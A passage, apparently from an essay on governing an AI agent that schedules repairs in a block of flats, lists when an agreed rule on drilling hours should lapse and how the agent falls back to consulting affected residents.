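- A household's needs change. One message about a newborn baby or a new medical device should be enough to suspend the rule for that flat, even if it still suits everyone else.
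- The rule does more harm than people expected. Few complaints would be weak evidence that it works, so the agent could ask five randomly chosen households after every tenth job. With 50 jobs a year, this costs 50 in interruptions.
- The owner replaces the model that runs the agent. The wording stays the same, but the new model may interpret "seriously ill" or "emergency" differently. The developer can run last year's jobs through both models, and residents should review any decisions that differ.
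- The agreed period ends. Without an end date, people who no longer like the rule have to organise to get rid of it, while the owner only has to wait.

Usually only part of the rule will lapse. A new baby in flat 9, for example, is no reason to reopen the drilling hours for the whole building. Until residents agree on a replacement for that part, the agent should go back to asking the people affected, or take the most protective option if there is no time to ask. This will sometimes delay the owner's repairs, which gives her a reason to start the next consultation before the old rule expires.
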